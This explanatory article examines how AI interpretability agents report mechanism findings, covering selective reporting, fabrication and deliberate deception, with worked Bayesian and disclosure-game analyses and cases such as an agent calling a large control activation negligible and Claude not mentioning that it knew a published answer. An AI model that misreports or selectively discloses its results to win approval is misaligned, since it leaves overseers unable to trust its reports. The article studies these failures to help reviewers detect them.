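# Selective reporting and deliberate deception by AI agents that write interpretability findings

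## How an AI agent investigates a model and what its reader sees

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts inside a neural network produce its outputs, and how. For years people did this by hand, one small piece of a model at a time. Since about 2024, researchers have been handing more and more of the work to interpretability agents, language models that use tools to design and run experiments on a network's internals and then write up the findings. The network under study, called the subject model, may be the agent's own model or a copy of it. Some of these systems now cover most of the research cycle. *Mechanist* (2026) presents one that starts from a topic a person types in. Separate agents then form hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 interpretability methods, check the results and revise the hypotheses.

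The agent usually ends by reporting a mechanism claim, a claim about how certain internal parts of a model produce a certain behaviour, along with some of the evidence. The reader has rarely watched the experiments. An agent can therefore mislead the reader without writing a false sentence, through what it includes and what it leaves out, whether or not it intends to.

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still use as a test bed, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent investigate one of the parts involved, attention head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9). The agent concluded that this head finds the person who isn't giving and promotes that person's name as the next word. Suppose a reader gets this conclusion in one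 paragraph, supported by three prompts from the agent's notes. When Gregory was the giver, the head placed 0.81 of its attention on Joseph. When Kenneth was the giver, it placed 0.87 on Ryan, and when Joshua was the giver, it placed 0.87 on Stephanie.

The numbers are real and fit the claim. But the agent also planned tests with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), with the two names in reverse order, and with three people in the scene. If the head had failed all of these tests and the agent had left them out, the reader would see the same paragraph and the same three prompts.

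### The parts of a model and how to test them

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information to a token's position from earlier tokens. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies mostly from those with high weights. At the final "to" of the sentence above, head 9.9 gives most of its weight to "Mary". Each layer also has an MLP block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately.

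A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept, such as Portuguese text or domestic cats. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set a stricter bar, under which changing the feature must also change the model's behaviour in the matching way. Single neurons often make poor features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary,

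$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction that belongs to entry $f$, $z_f$ is how strongly that entry is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once, so that on any given token nearly all the $z_f$ are zero.

Whether an agent can tell what a dictionary entry stands for depends on which texts it tries. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the best entry for a given concept in dictionaries of 131,072 entries each. One agent, Claude Opus 5, was looking for "cat" and found an entry that reached an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill. The same entry reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", because it was responding to the letters c-a-t. Sentences about cats alone would not have distinguished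 it from a rival entry, which reached 30.96 on the windowsill sentence. The rival reached only 1.27 on "Copycat killer" and zero on "Catalytic converter", and the agent rightly chose it.

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out a task. In the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence, some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a few late heads, including 9.9, copy the remaining name to the output.

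Weights and activations show only correlations, so researchers intervene to find causes. Ablation removes or replaces a part's output to see what changes. When the agent ablated head 9.9, the probability of the correct name fell by 0.08 to 0.16. Activation patching is more targeted, since it replaces a part's output with that part's output on another prompt and measures the effect. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A tiny model outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The paper's agent guessed that the first MLP block detects x, and planned to swap the block's output between x and non-x positions. If the guess is right, the model should count a "c" as an x and an x as a "c".

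### From twenty prompts to one paragraph

Haklay and colleagues' system runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. A human researcher supplies a task, a list of the heads and MLP blocks that belong to the circuit, and 20 prompts that exercise the circuit. The agent then examines the components one at a time, starting each with ready-made results on 10 of the prompts. These results show where a head's attention went and include the output of the "logit lens", a tool that translates a component's output into the next words it favours.

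The agent then works in rounds. In each round, it comments on the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests a new batch of experiments, stating the purpose of each. It can request attention patterns, the logit lens, activation patching, and a utility that lists the position of every token. A separate program runs these requests on the subject model and returns the output.

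In the published round for head 9.9, the agent saw the attention go to Joseph, Ryan and Stephanie and proposed five explanations. The head might find the recipient in scenes of giving, find "the other person" whatever the verb, favour whoever comes first in "X and Y", attend to names near the start of the text, or combine the meaning of the verb with the grammar of "to". The tests with new verbs, reversed names and a third person were sensible, because the five explanations predict different results. In other experiments on the same task, the agent tried a company sending a proposal to a client, to see whether the pattern holds for things other than people.

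The investigation has no fixed number of rounds and ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis without asking for more experiments. The standing instructions require the agent to use patching, and they ask it to be concise and give one unified explanation that covers most of the prompts, addresses any significant exceptions, and ends with a summary of one to three sentences. These requests are reasonable, but they leave the agent to judge which exceptions are significant and encourage a single tidy explanation.

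Across all the tasks, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds for each component, and a single call can cover several prompts. The agent condenses this work into a concise description with a brief summary of key evidence. In its final write-up for head 9.9, it calls the head a "human recipient identification" mechanism, gives a typical range for the attention weight (0.7 to 0.95) and the effect of ablation, and adds that the head does not respond to companies or celestial bodies. It also claims high accuracy "across diverse prompts", but it doesn't list those prompts or say how many there were, so a reader can't work out how often the pattern failed.

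Claude then sorts the components into groups with a shared function, using these descriptions and the evidence attached to them. It runs no new experiments at this step, so anything the component descriptions left out is also missing from the higher-level account of the circuit.

### How the agent compared with human experts

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent against six circuit analyses that human researchers had published. The tasks included choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, completing acronyms, and tracking which object is in which box. A second language model, GPT-5, tried to match each of the agent's explanations to one of the experts'. Agreement was fairly high, though usually short of a full match. On this evidence, the agent looks competitive with people.

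Haklay and colleagues also ran a comparison that makes this result harder to interpret. They gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results (10 prompts, every tool, and randomly chosen prompts for the patching) and had it write its explanations in a single pass, with no experiments of its own. This one-shot version did about as well as the agent. The agent's own experiments may have added little, but Haklay and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that a score based on final answers cannot measure the quality of an investigation. Both may be true. Either way, a careful investigation and a single pass over the data can produce descriptions that look equally good to a reader.

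Memory is a further complication. When the authors simply asked Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, with no experiments and no web access, it listed the heads by number along with their published roles. Yet during the analysis it never stated that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary. To see how far it depended on memory, the authors corrupted the experimental results before the model saw them. They shuffled each result and blended the shuffled version with the true one, in the proportion

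$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

Accuracy dropped sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so the experiments did matter. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The test does not show whether the model could still detect the true pattern despite the noise or filled in what it missed from memory.

The human explanations were also an unreliable standard of comparison. In Pythia-160M, another small research model, published work describes head 2.6 as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 texts from a large general corpus, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them, so the label does not describe what the head does in the other 58%. The box-tracking task has similar cases. In one, experts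 had described a group of 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but on 500 examples one of those heads gave the correct object its highest attention only 2% of the time. These labels seem incomplete rather than wrong, because a head can behave as described on the original task and differently elsewhere.

For these reasons the paper also reports a measure that needs no experts. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged, and a good grouping puts such interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 over five tasks, random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's, on average, between −0.13 and 0.07. By this measure the agent found some real structure, but on every task its average score was lower than the experts'.

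### What the agent decides on the reader's behalf

Any researcher makes choices that the reader of a paper never sees. An interpretability agent makes many such choices, often with no colleague watching.

The agent chooses the prompts it tests the model with. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system for explaining features in which the agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 that should not. The test is harder when the second 12 look more like texts that would activate the feature. Agents also differ in how much they test. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 different texts per investigation, while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote about 33.

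The agent chooses which features to examine. Claude Opus 5 compared about 80 candidates per investigation, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared about 14. In 21 of Sonnet 5's 60 investigations, the feature that human experts had picked appeared in its search results, but it never tested that feature directly. An agent can report on the feature it selected without mentioning a better candidate that it passed over.

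The agent chooses the intervention. It can ablate a component by setting its output to zero, substituting an average, or patching in the output from another prompt, and these methods can give different results. Patching is especially sensitive to the choice of the other prompt. Haklay and colleagues warn in their instructions to the agent that a patch with no effect may mean either that the component is irrelevant or that both prompts carry the same information. An agent can also skip interventions. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 circuits without prescribing a procedure. It ran causal tests in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in 4 inferred the answer from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

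The agent chooses the metric. GPT-5.6 Sol selected a Portuguese feature that got a perfect 100 for separating Portuguese from other text. The same feature got 3.97 for how prominent it was among all the features active on Portuguese text, on a scale where the experts' feature scores 100. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would have a very different idea of the feature from one who saw only the second.

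The agent often decides when to stop, and therefore whether to test a promising result again. Designers can set a limit instead, but this creates other problems. In Khan and colleagues' system, the agent gets three attempts at a hypothesis for each component. If all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on, so the final account can include failed hypotheses alongside explanations that passed their tests.

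Finally, the agent chooses what to write up. This choice matters most, because it can hide all the others. True results are weaker evidence when someone has selected them for what they show, and readers can learn about the selection only from the write-up. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system logs every prompt, metric and intervention. A full log of this kind, with the agent's prompts, tool calls, outputs and files, is called a run record, and it helps only if somebody reads it.

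### Error, fabrication, selective reporting and deception

A misleading report can come about in several ways, and it is worth keeping them apart, since they call for different remedies.

In an honest error, the agent reports what it believes to be true but is mistaken. Claude Opus 5 did well on cats but badly on Portuguese. It wrote matching texts in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English text (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). It drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence it had, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything.

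Fabrication means reporting results that no experiment produced, or changing real ones. Haklay and colleagues explicitly forbid their agent from generating experiment results itself, which suggests they saw a need for the rule.

In selective reporting, every result is genuine, but the agent chooses which results to report based on what they show and does not say how it chose them. This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent told to be brief must leave out nearly everything, and it may omit an odd result because it believes the result is noise.

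Deception is reporting with the aim of making the reader believe something false. Unlike the others, it is defined by the agent's purpose, not by the state of the evidence. A deceiving agent may fabricate evidence, or it may report evidence selectively, in which case a fact-check will find no false sentences in its report.

Another case from Tan and colleagues shows how little a reader can tell from a report about what the agent did or intended. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of a patient's symptoms. One of its control texts was a medical history with no symptoms, about a married 55-year-old accountant who didn't smoke, had no allergies and whose father had died of a heart attack. The agent's preferred feature should have been inactive on this text, but its activation reached 70.25. In its report, the agent described this as negligible and recommended the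 feature anyway. Tan and colleagues treat this as a misreading of the evidence, which is probably right, but an agent that understood the result and wanted the feature accepted could have written the same report. Leaving out the control text would have been selective reporting, and the reader would have had no reason to suspect that the text existed. If the agent had fabricated the result by writing 0.25 instead of 70.25, the report would have looked even better.

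A reviewer with the run record could detect invented numbers, which have no matching tool output, and tests that the write-up omitted. Intent is much harder to establish, because carelessness could produce the same record as deliberate deception. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in models that explain their own behaviour. They distinguish confabulation, where a model gives a fluent account that does not reflect its actual computation, from strategic misreporting, where it deliberately conceals something, and they note that the explanation looks plausible in both cases. In a mild example, Claude knew the published answer for the Mary-and-John circuit but did not mention this while it worked. Perhaps it failed to connect the task with what it knew, saw no reason to bring it up, or preferred to credit the experiments. The published write-up for head 9.9 would read the same in all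 three cases.

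## How choosing the examples weakens true evidence

A write-up may show a few prompts on which the agent's description of a component holds. How much these should persuade a reader depends on the prompts themselves and on how the agent chose them from all the prompts it tried.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Take two hypotheses about a component, $H_1$ and $H_2$. After reading a report, the reader should multiply the odds between them by a likelihood ratio:

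$$\frac{P(H_1\mid \text{report})}{P(H_2\mid \text{report})}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid H_1)}{P(\text{report}\mid H_2)}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if $H_1$ is true, divided by the probability of getting it if $H_2$ is true. Both probabilities depend on how the agent decides what to show. If it shows every result, a page full of successes is unlikely unless the description is good. But an agent that shows only successes will produce such a page whether or not the description is good, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reader learns almost nothing from the page.

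### Ten prompts, chosen in two ways

The published description of the "previous-token head" held on only 42% of Haklay and colleagues' texts. Suppose a reader who doesn't know this figure is weighing the hypothesis that the description always fits against the hypothesis that it fits 42% of the time. An agent's report gives ten prompts, and the description fits all ten.

If the agent drew ten prompts at random and reported all of them, and the description fit every one, the report is strong evidence that the description always fits. Ten fits would be certain if it always fits, but would have a probability of $0.42^{10}$, or about 0.00017, if it fits 42% of the time. The ratio is about 5,900 to 1, so a reader who began with even odds on these two possibilities should now be 99.98% sure that the description always fits.

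Now suppose that the agent tried 40 random prompts and reported ten that fit. If the description always fits, the agent could certainly do this. If it fits 42% of the time, the agent would expect about 17 fits among the 40, and the probability of at least ten is

$$\sum_{j=10}^{40}\binom{40}{j}\,0.42^{\,j}\,0.58^{\,40-j}\approx 0.992.$$

The same ten examples now favour "always fits" by only 1.01 to 1, which raises a probability of 50% to just 50.2%. Every example is true in both cases, so a fact-checker who reran the ten prompts would confirm them all but couldn't tell which case it was.

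The evidence weakens quickly as the number of hidden attempts grows:

| Prompts tried | Chance of at least ten fits if the true rate is 42% | How far ten reported fits favour "always fits" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017% | 5,900 to 1 |
| 15 | 4.8% | 21 to 1 |
| 20 | 31% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 30 | 88% | 1.14 to 1 |
| 40 | 99% | 1.01 to 1 |

Forty prompts is a reasonable number, since GPT-5.6 Sol averaged well over twice as many in Tan and colleagues' experiments. An agent that keeps trying prompts until ten fit will need about 24 on average. Because it always finds ten eventually, those examples provide no evidence.

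The omitted prompts would have settled the question, because a single failure refutes the claim that the description always fits. Even if the claim were only that it fits 95% of the time, a full report of 17 fits and 23 failures would favour a fit rate of 42% over one of 95% by more than a billion billion to one.

In practice the reader rarely knows which rule the agent followed. Let $s$ be the probability, in the reader's judgement, that the agent picked its ten fits out of 40, and suppose that $s$ is the same under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio becomes

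$$\frac{1}{(1-s)\,0.42^{10}+s\,(0.992)}.$$

With $s$ at 1%, the ten examples favour "always fits" by about 99 to 1, and with $s$ at 10%, by about 10 to 1. So a mild suspicion of selection is enough to remove most of the evidence's strength. More examples of the same kind barely help, because an agent that selects could supply those too. Information about the selection rule would help the reader much more than another ten prompts.

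### Ablations that seem to work

The same thing happens with interventions. Researchers often use a significance test to decide whether an ablation had a real effect, and at the usual 5% level an ablation that does nothing will appear to have an effect one time in twenty. If an agent runs 20 independent ablations and none of them does anything, the chance of at least one apparent effect is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

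An agent that tests many components and reports only the one that "worked" may describe that test accurately, but the result is weak evidence. Suppose the test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the agent ablates only one component, named in advance, a positive result favours a real effect by 0.80 to 0.05, or 16 to 1. If it ablates 20 components and reports that one of them mattered, the result favours "one of the twenty matters" over "none of them does" by only 1.4 to 1.

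An agent can run 20 tests on only five components by ablating each one in two ways and measuring each ablation with two metrics. Tests that share components and prompts are not independent, so the chance of at least one false effect would usually be somewhat below 64%, but it would still be far above the 5% that a reader shown only one test would expect.

One standard correction is to require each of the 20 tests to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false effect back to about 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know there were 20 tests.

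### Why no intent is needed

The ratio is 1.01 to 1 whether the agent hid the failures to win approval or left them out in good faith, because these calculations don't include the agent's motives.

Selection can occur even when the agent runs a single analysis and reports all of it. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. A researcher makes reasonable choices during the analysis, but different data would have led to different choices. For example, if an interpretability agent's first prompts all describe someone giving something, it may describe a head as a "recipient" head and then write more prompts about giving. If it had started with sentences about talking, it might have chosen and tested a different description.

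Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how much such choices can change the conclusions of AI agents analysing ordinary datasets rather than neural networks. In about 5,000 runs, each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all the other decisions itself. A separate AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected about a third of the runs as invalid. The results of the remaining runs still differed, and on a question about television news and political views, they differed even in the direction of the effect.

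Bertran and colleagues also varied the wording of the task. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt openly encouraged the agent to hunt for a supporting analysis than when it called the hypothesis implausible. The auditor narrowed this gap but did not close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference, so most of the steering came from instructions to look for support. An agent without such instructions is less of a worry in this respect, but valid runs still disagree. A person who runs several neutral agents and passes on the most convincing report has selected among them, perhaps without thinking of it as selection.

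The evidence an agent finds first also affects what it reads next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, studied agents that search for documents and write cited reports. An early document in favour of a claim can lead the agent to search for similar ones, open more of them and stop before it finds the counterevidence. In one experiment, the researchers used questions from medical reviews and changed only the order of the available studies. They scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. The average score of the studies the agents read differed by about 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first. The resulting reports could lean different ways even if they cited every study accurately.

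The same work includes a way to correct for selection if the system logs the probability with which the agent picked each document. A reader can then give more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. Xiao and colleagues prove that this recovers the average of the whole set in expectation, provided that every document had some chance of selection and every search round had some chance of taking place. If the agent could never have reached a share $\rho$ of the documents, the reader can only narrow the average to a range of width $2\rho$, on a scale from −1 to 1. In short searches the raw correction was noisy, with a slightly larger typical error (0.19) than a plain average of the documents read (0.17). A stabilised version reduced the error to 0.16.

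It is hard to see how to apply this to an agent that writes its own prompts, because the agent has no fixed set of prompts to choose from. There is also usually no record of how likely it was to write one prompt rather than another.

### When the reader knows how much evidence there is

Economists have studied a closely related problem since the early 1980s. A seller knows more than the buyer about a product and cannot lie about it, but may withhold some of what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a sensible buyer can prevent the seller from showing the good evidence and hiding the rest.

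His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. The buyer knows the seller has counted them. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Since the buyer always assumes the lowest number consistent with the statement, the seller does best by giving the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

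Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has $N$ pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. If the buyer understands how the salesman chooses what to report, the salesman conceals nothing that matters. He can always disclose everything, so he never settles for a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. The buyer's estimates are also right on average, because the buyer understands how the reports are chosen. Since no estimate is too low, none can be too high either.

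The argument applies to an interpretability agent that tests 40 prompts and reports ten fits. A sceptical reader who knows that 40 were tested assumes that the other 30 failed and puts the success rate at 25%. If the agent actually had 17 fits, it could raise that estimate to 42.5% by showing all of them. An agent that wants to look good therefore reveals the true rate. An agent that doesn't reason this far ahead may still show only ten, but then the reader will underestimate the head's success rate rather than overestimate it.

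As Milgrom explains, the argument depends on a demanding condition. The buyer must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know," not just that a particular fact is true.

A limit on length also weakens the argument. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ pieces of data. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the $k$ best, and the buyer assumes only that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. When prompts either fit or fail, and all those shown fit, this assumption tells the reader nothing about the rest. If the agent had room for only ten examples, the reader can't take the absence of an eleventh as a sign that there wasn't one. Instructions to be concise, like those Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, have this side effect. A count would avoid it, since "17 of 40" takes up less space than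 one example, but the reader needs a way to check the count.

### When the reader does not know what evidence exists

Milgrom noted that the buyer might be unable to verify $N$, but set that case aside. Readers of an agent's write-up are usually in that position. Dye (1985) gave the best-known treatment in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, where he asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect future earnings. In the version economists now use, the receiver can't tell whether the sender has a piece of evidence. Senders disclose evidence above some threshold and withhold evidence below it, and the receiver can't distinguish those who withhold evidence from those who have none.

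A small example shows why scepticism no longer works. Suppose an agent may have tested its description on new kinds of prompts, in which case it knows the fraction on which the description held. The reader thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent ran this test, and considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the agent wants the reader's estimate of this fraction to be as high as possible, it will report fractions above one third and conceal the rest.

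This is stable because a reader who hears nothing about the test will estimate the result at exactly one third. The reader hears nothing in two cases, each with a 25% chance. In the first, the agent never ran the test, and the best estimate is 1/2. In the second, the agent ran it and got a result below one third (75% times one third), and the average is 1/6. The reader's estimate is halfway between the two, so the agent gains by reporting only results above one third. Even a reader who knows exactly what the agent is doing and reasons correctly can't assume the worst, because the agent may not have run the test.

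If $p$ is the probability that the agent ran the test, the threshold in this example is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

At $p=0.99$ the agent conceals only results below 1/11, and at $p=1$ it conceals nothing, as in Grossman's case. So what the reader knows about whether a test was run affects which results the agent discloses. Dye found something similar in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, using a model where investors may learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the lower the firm's threshold for disclosing.

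Later models allow for more evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a pattern common in this literature, in which unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that there is no more. Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies the case closest to an agent with a long run record. The sender has a large dataset of unknown size and may drop any observations before showing the rest. This lets the sender imitate the data that a better state of the world would have produced, with the drawback that the dataset gets visibly smaller.

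Suppose a head fits an agent's description on 17 prompts and fails to fit it on 23. If the agent leaves out 22 of the failures, its report will look the same as one from an agent that tested only 18 prompts on a head that nearly always fits its description. Readers tend to trust a report more when it includes an exception, but on Gao's analysis the exception is weak evidence that the report is complete, because an agent imitating a complete dataset has reason to include what a complete one would contain.

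Gao also shows that senders with a lot of data about a bad state gain, because they can discard much of it and still have enough to report. Senders with little data, or with a good state to report, lose because the receiver is suspicious even though they disclose everything. An honest agent that tested ten random prompts and got ten fits is in this position, and the reader is being fair in rating its evidence at 10 to 1 instead of 5,900 to 1. The advantage of dropping observations disappears as the reader becomes certain of the dataset's size. A reader who knows that there were 40 prompts can see that a report on 18 of them is incomplete.

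### When a chosen sample still informs

Selection does not always leave the reader worse off. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a reader who sees $n$ random results with one who sees the $n$ highest out of $k$, chosen by someone who wants to persuade. The second reader knows $k$. Which reader makes better decisions depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

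In the simplest version, each result is the true effect $\theta$ plus random noise, and the reader sees a single result. The highest of $k$ results will usually be above $\theta$, but a reader who knows $k$ can subtract the expected inflation. The remaining error depends on how much the highest result varies around its own average. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 above $\theta$, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so after the subtraction it is a better guide to $\theta$ than a random result. If the noise is exponential, which has a thicker upper tail, the standard deviation rises from 1 for a random result to 1.24 for the highest of ten, so the highest result is a worse guide than a random one even after the subtraction.

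Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the effect of a larger $k$ depends on the noise's cumulative distribution function $F$. It always helps the reader of a single result if $-\log F$ is log-concave (its logarithm curves downward) and always harms the reader if $-\log F$ is log-convex (its logarithm curves upward). With Gumbel noise, the boundary case, selection only adds a constant $\log k$ to the result. With normal noise, the reader learns the true effect exactly in the limit as $k$ grows.

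Even with normally distributed noise, the kind of selection matters. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the reader is worse off if a result comes from a distribution cut off below a fixed value. An agent that reports the strongest of ten ablation effects may thus be more informative than one that reports an effect chosen at random, while an agent that draws only from effects above 0.1 is less informative.

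These theorems should give readers of interpretability reports little reassurance. They assume that $\theta$ is the same for every result and that the reader knows the shape of the noise. If an attention head matters a lot on some prompts and not at all on others, its strongest effect is a poor guide to its typical one. The theorems also assume continuous results, so they do not cover prompts that are scored only as fitting or failing.

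When each prompt either fits the description or fails, a reader who knows how many prompts were tried can still get a rough lower bound on the success rate from a chosen sample. For example, a head that fits its description 10% of the time would produce at least ten fits in 40 prompts only about once in 200 attempts, so ten fits chosen from 40 prompts are strong evidence against a rate that low. They cannot distinguish a head that fits 42% of the time from one that always fits.

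A reader who doesn't know $k$ can't subtract the right amount. With normal noise, the strongest of 500 results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations higher than the strongest of five, even though the component is the same. Di Tillio and colleagues find that small uncertainty about $k$ preserves any benefits of selection, but larger uncertainty tends to harm the reader. How much it harms the reader in general is an open problem. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen note that a selected sample with uncertain $k$ can still be better than a random one. A reader who suspects no selection at all is at greater risk, because as $k$ grows, they end up accepting the claim almost every time, whether or not it is true.

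In these models a reader can sometimes work out $k$ from the resources each extra trial takes and what the sender stands to gain. This is harder with an AI agent, because running another prompt takes very few resources and the agent's aims are uncertain. A reader could avoid the problem by drawing the prompts or replaying the agent. Otherwise the reader has to get the number of trials from the run record, including those the agent abandoned.

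## Why different mechanism claims can pass the same tests

Even if an agent discloses every prompt it tried, it has still chosen the tests and picked one explanation among those that fit the results. If other, incompatible explanations would have passed the same tests, passing them shows only that the agent's explanation is possible. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The data and assumptions behind a mechanism claim often allow more than one explanation, even in networks simple enough to check completely.

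### A network small enough to check exhaustively

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list candidate explanations and test them all. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Apart from some random noise, there are only four possible inputs, so the tests can cover them all without leaving out an unfavorable case.

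A full explanation of this network states where the computation happens and what it consists of. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both give the right output on all four inputs, but their intermediate results differ, so each implies a different claim about what the neurons compute.

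Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The circuit passes if it reproduces the network's outputs with everything else removed. The interpretation passes if each neuron's activations are consistent with the logical step it supposedly performs. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, using interchange interventions. They patch the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result and make the same swap in the algorithm. The alignment is perfect if the network's output always matches the algorithm's. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches and found that neither gave a unique answer:

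| What remained open | Test that every candidate passed | Candidates found |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit does the work | No errors when run on its own | 85 circuits |
| What a given circuit's neurons compute | Activations consistent with logical steps | About 536 readings per circuit |
| Which algorithm the network follows | Perfect interchange interventions | Both of the two algorithms tried |
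| Where in the activations an algorithm sits | Perfect interchange interventions | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 45,500 complete explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Many of them must be very similar, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection. But the search also excluded interpretations that spread one logical step over several neurons. The exact total matters less than the third row, where two different algorithms both got a perfect score on a strict causal test.

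The number of explanations that passed the tests grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

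### The same problem in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a standard search many times and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models and a copying task where the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C" with D. They varied the words by how common they were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits.

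The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and used different connections. An agent that published accurate diagrams of both would probably be wrong to conclude that the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with equally common words gave different circuits. As a control, the researchers trained small models that did use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

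This is milder than the XOR result, since the diagrams differ but the computation apparently doesn't. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built the opposite case, in which different computations produce the same behaviour. They devised six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 models for each algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers gave little evidence of which algorithm they used. Their internal representations were more informative. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, pairs of models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. Internal evidence can therefore rule out some explanations without identifying the right one. For real language models, however,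 the method needs a list of the components outside the circuit, so a mistake in identifying the circuit also affects the comparison.

### When either of two heads is enough

Sometimes the ambiguity comes from the choice of experiments. Suppose a model can produce some behaviour as long as at least one of two attention heads, A and B, is working. Removing both heads would abolish the behaviour, but an agent ablates each one separately and finds no change. It reports both results accurately, and the reader naturally concludes that neither head matters. Repeating the two experiments would give the same results, so it would not reveal the mistake.

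The table shows what each ablation would do under four different hypotheses:

| Ablation | Either head is enough | Both are needed | Only A matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | No change | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | No change |
| Remove B | No change | Behaviour lost | No change | No change |
| Remove both | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | No change |

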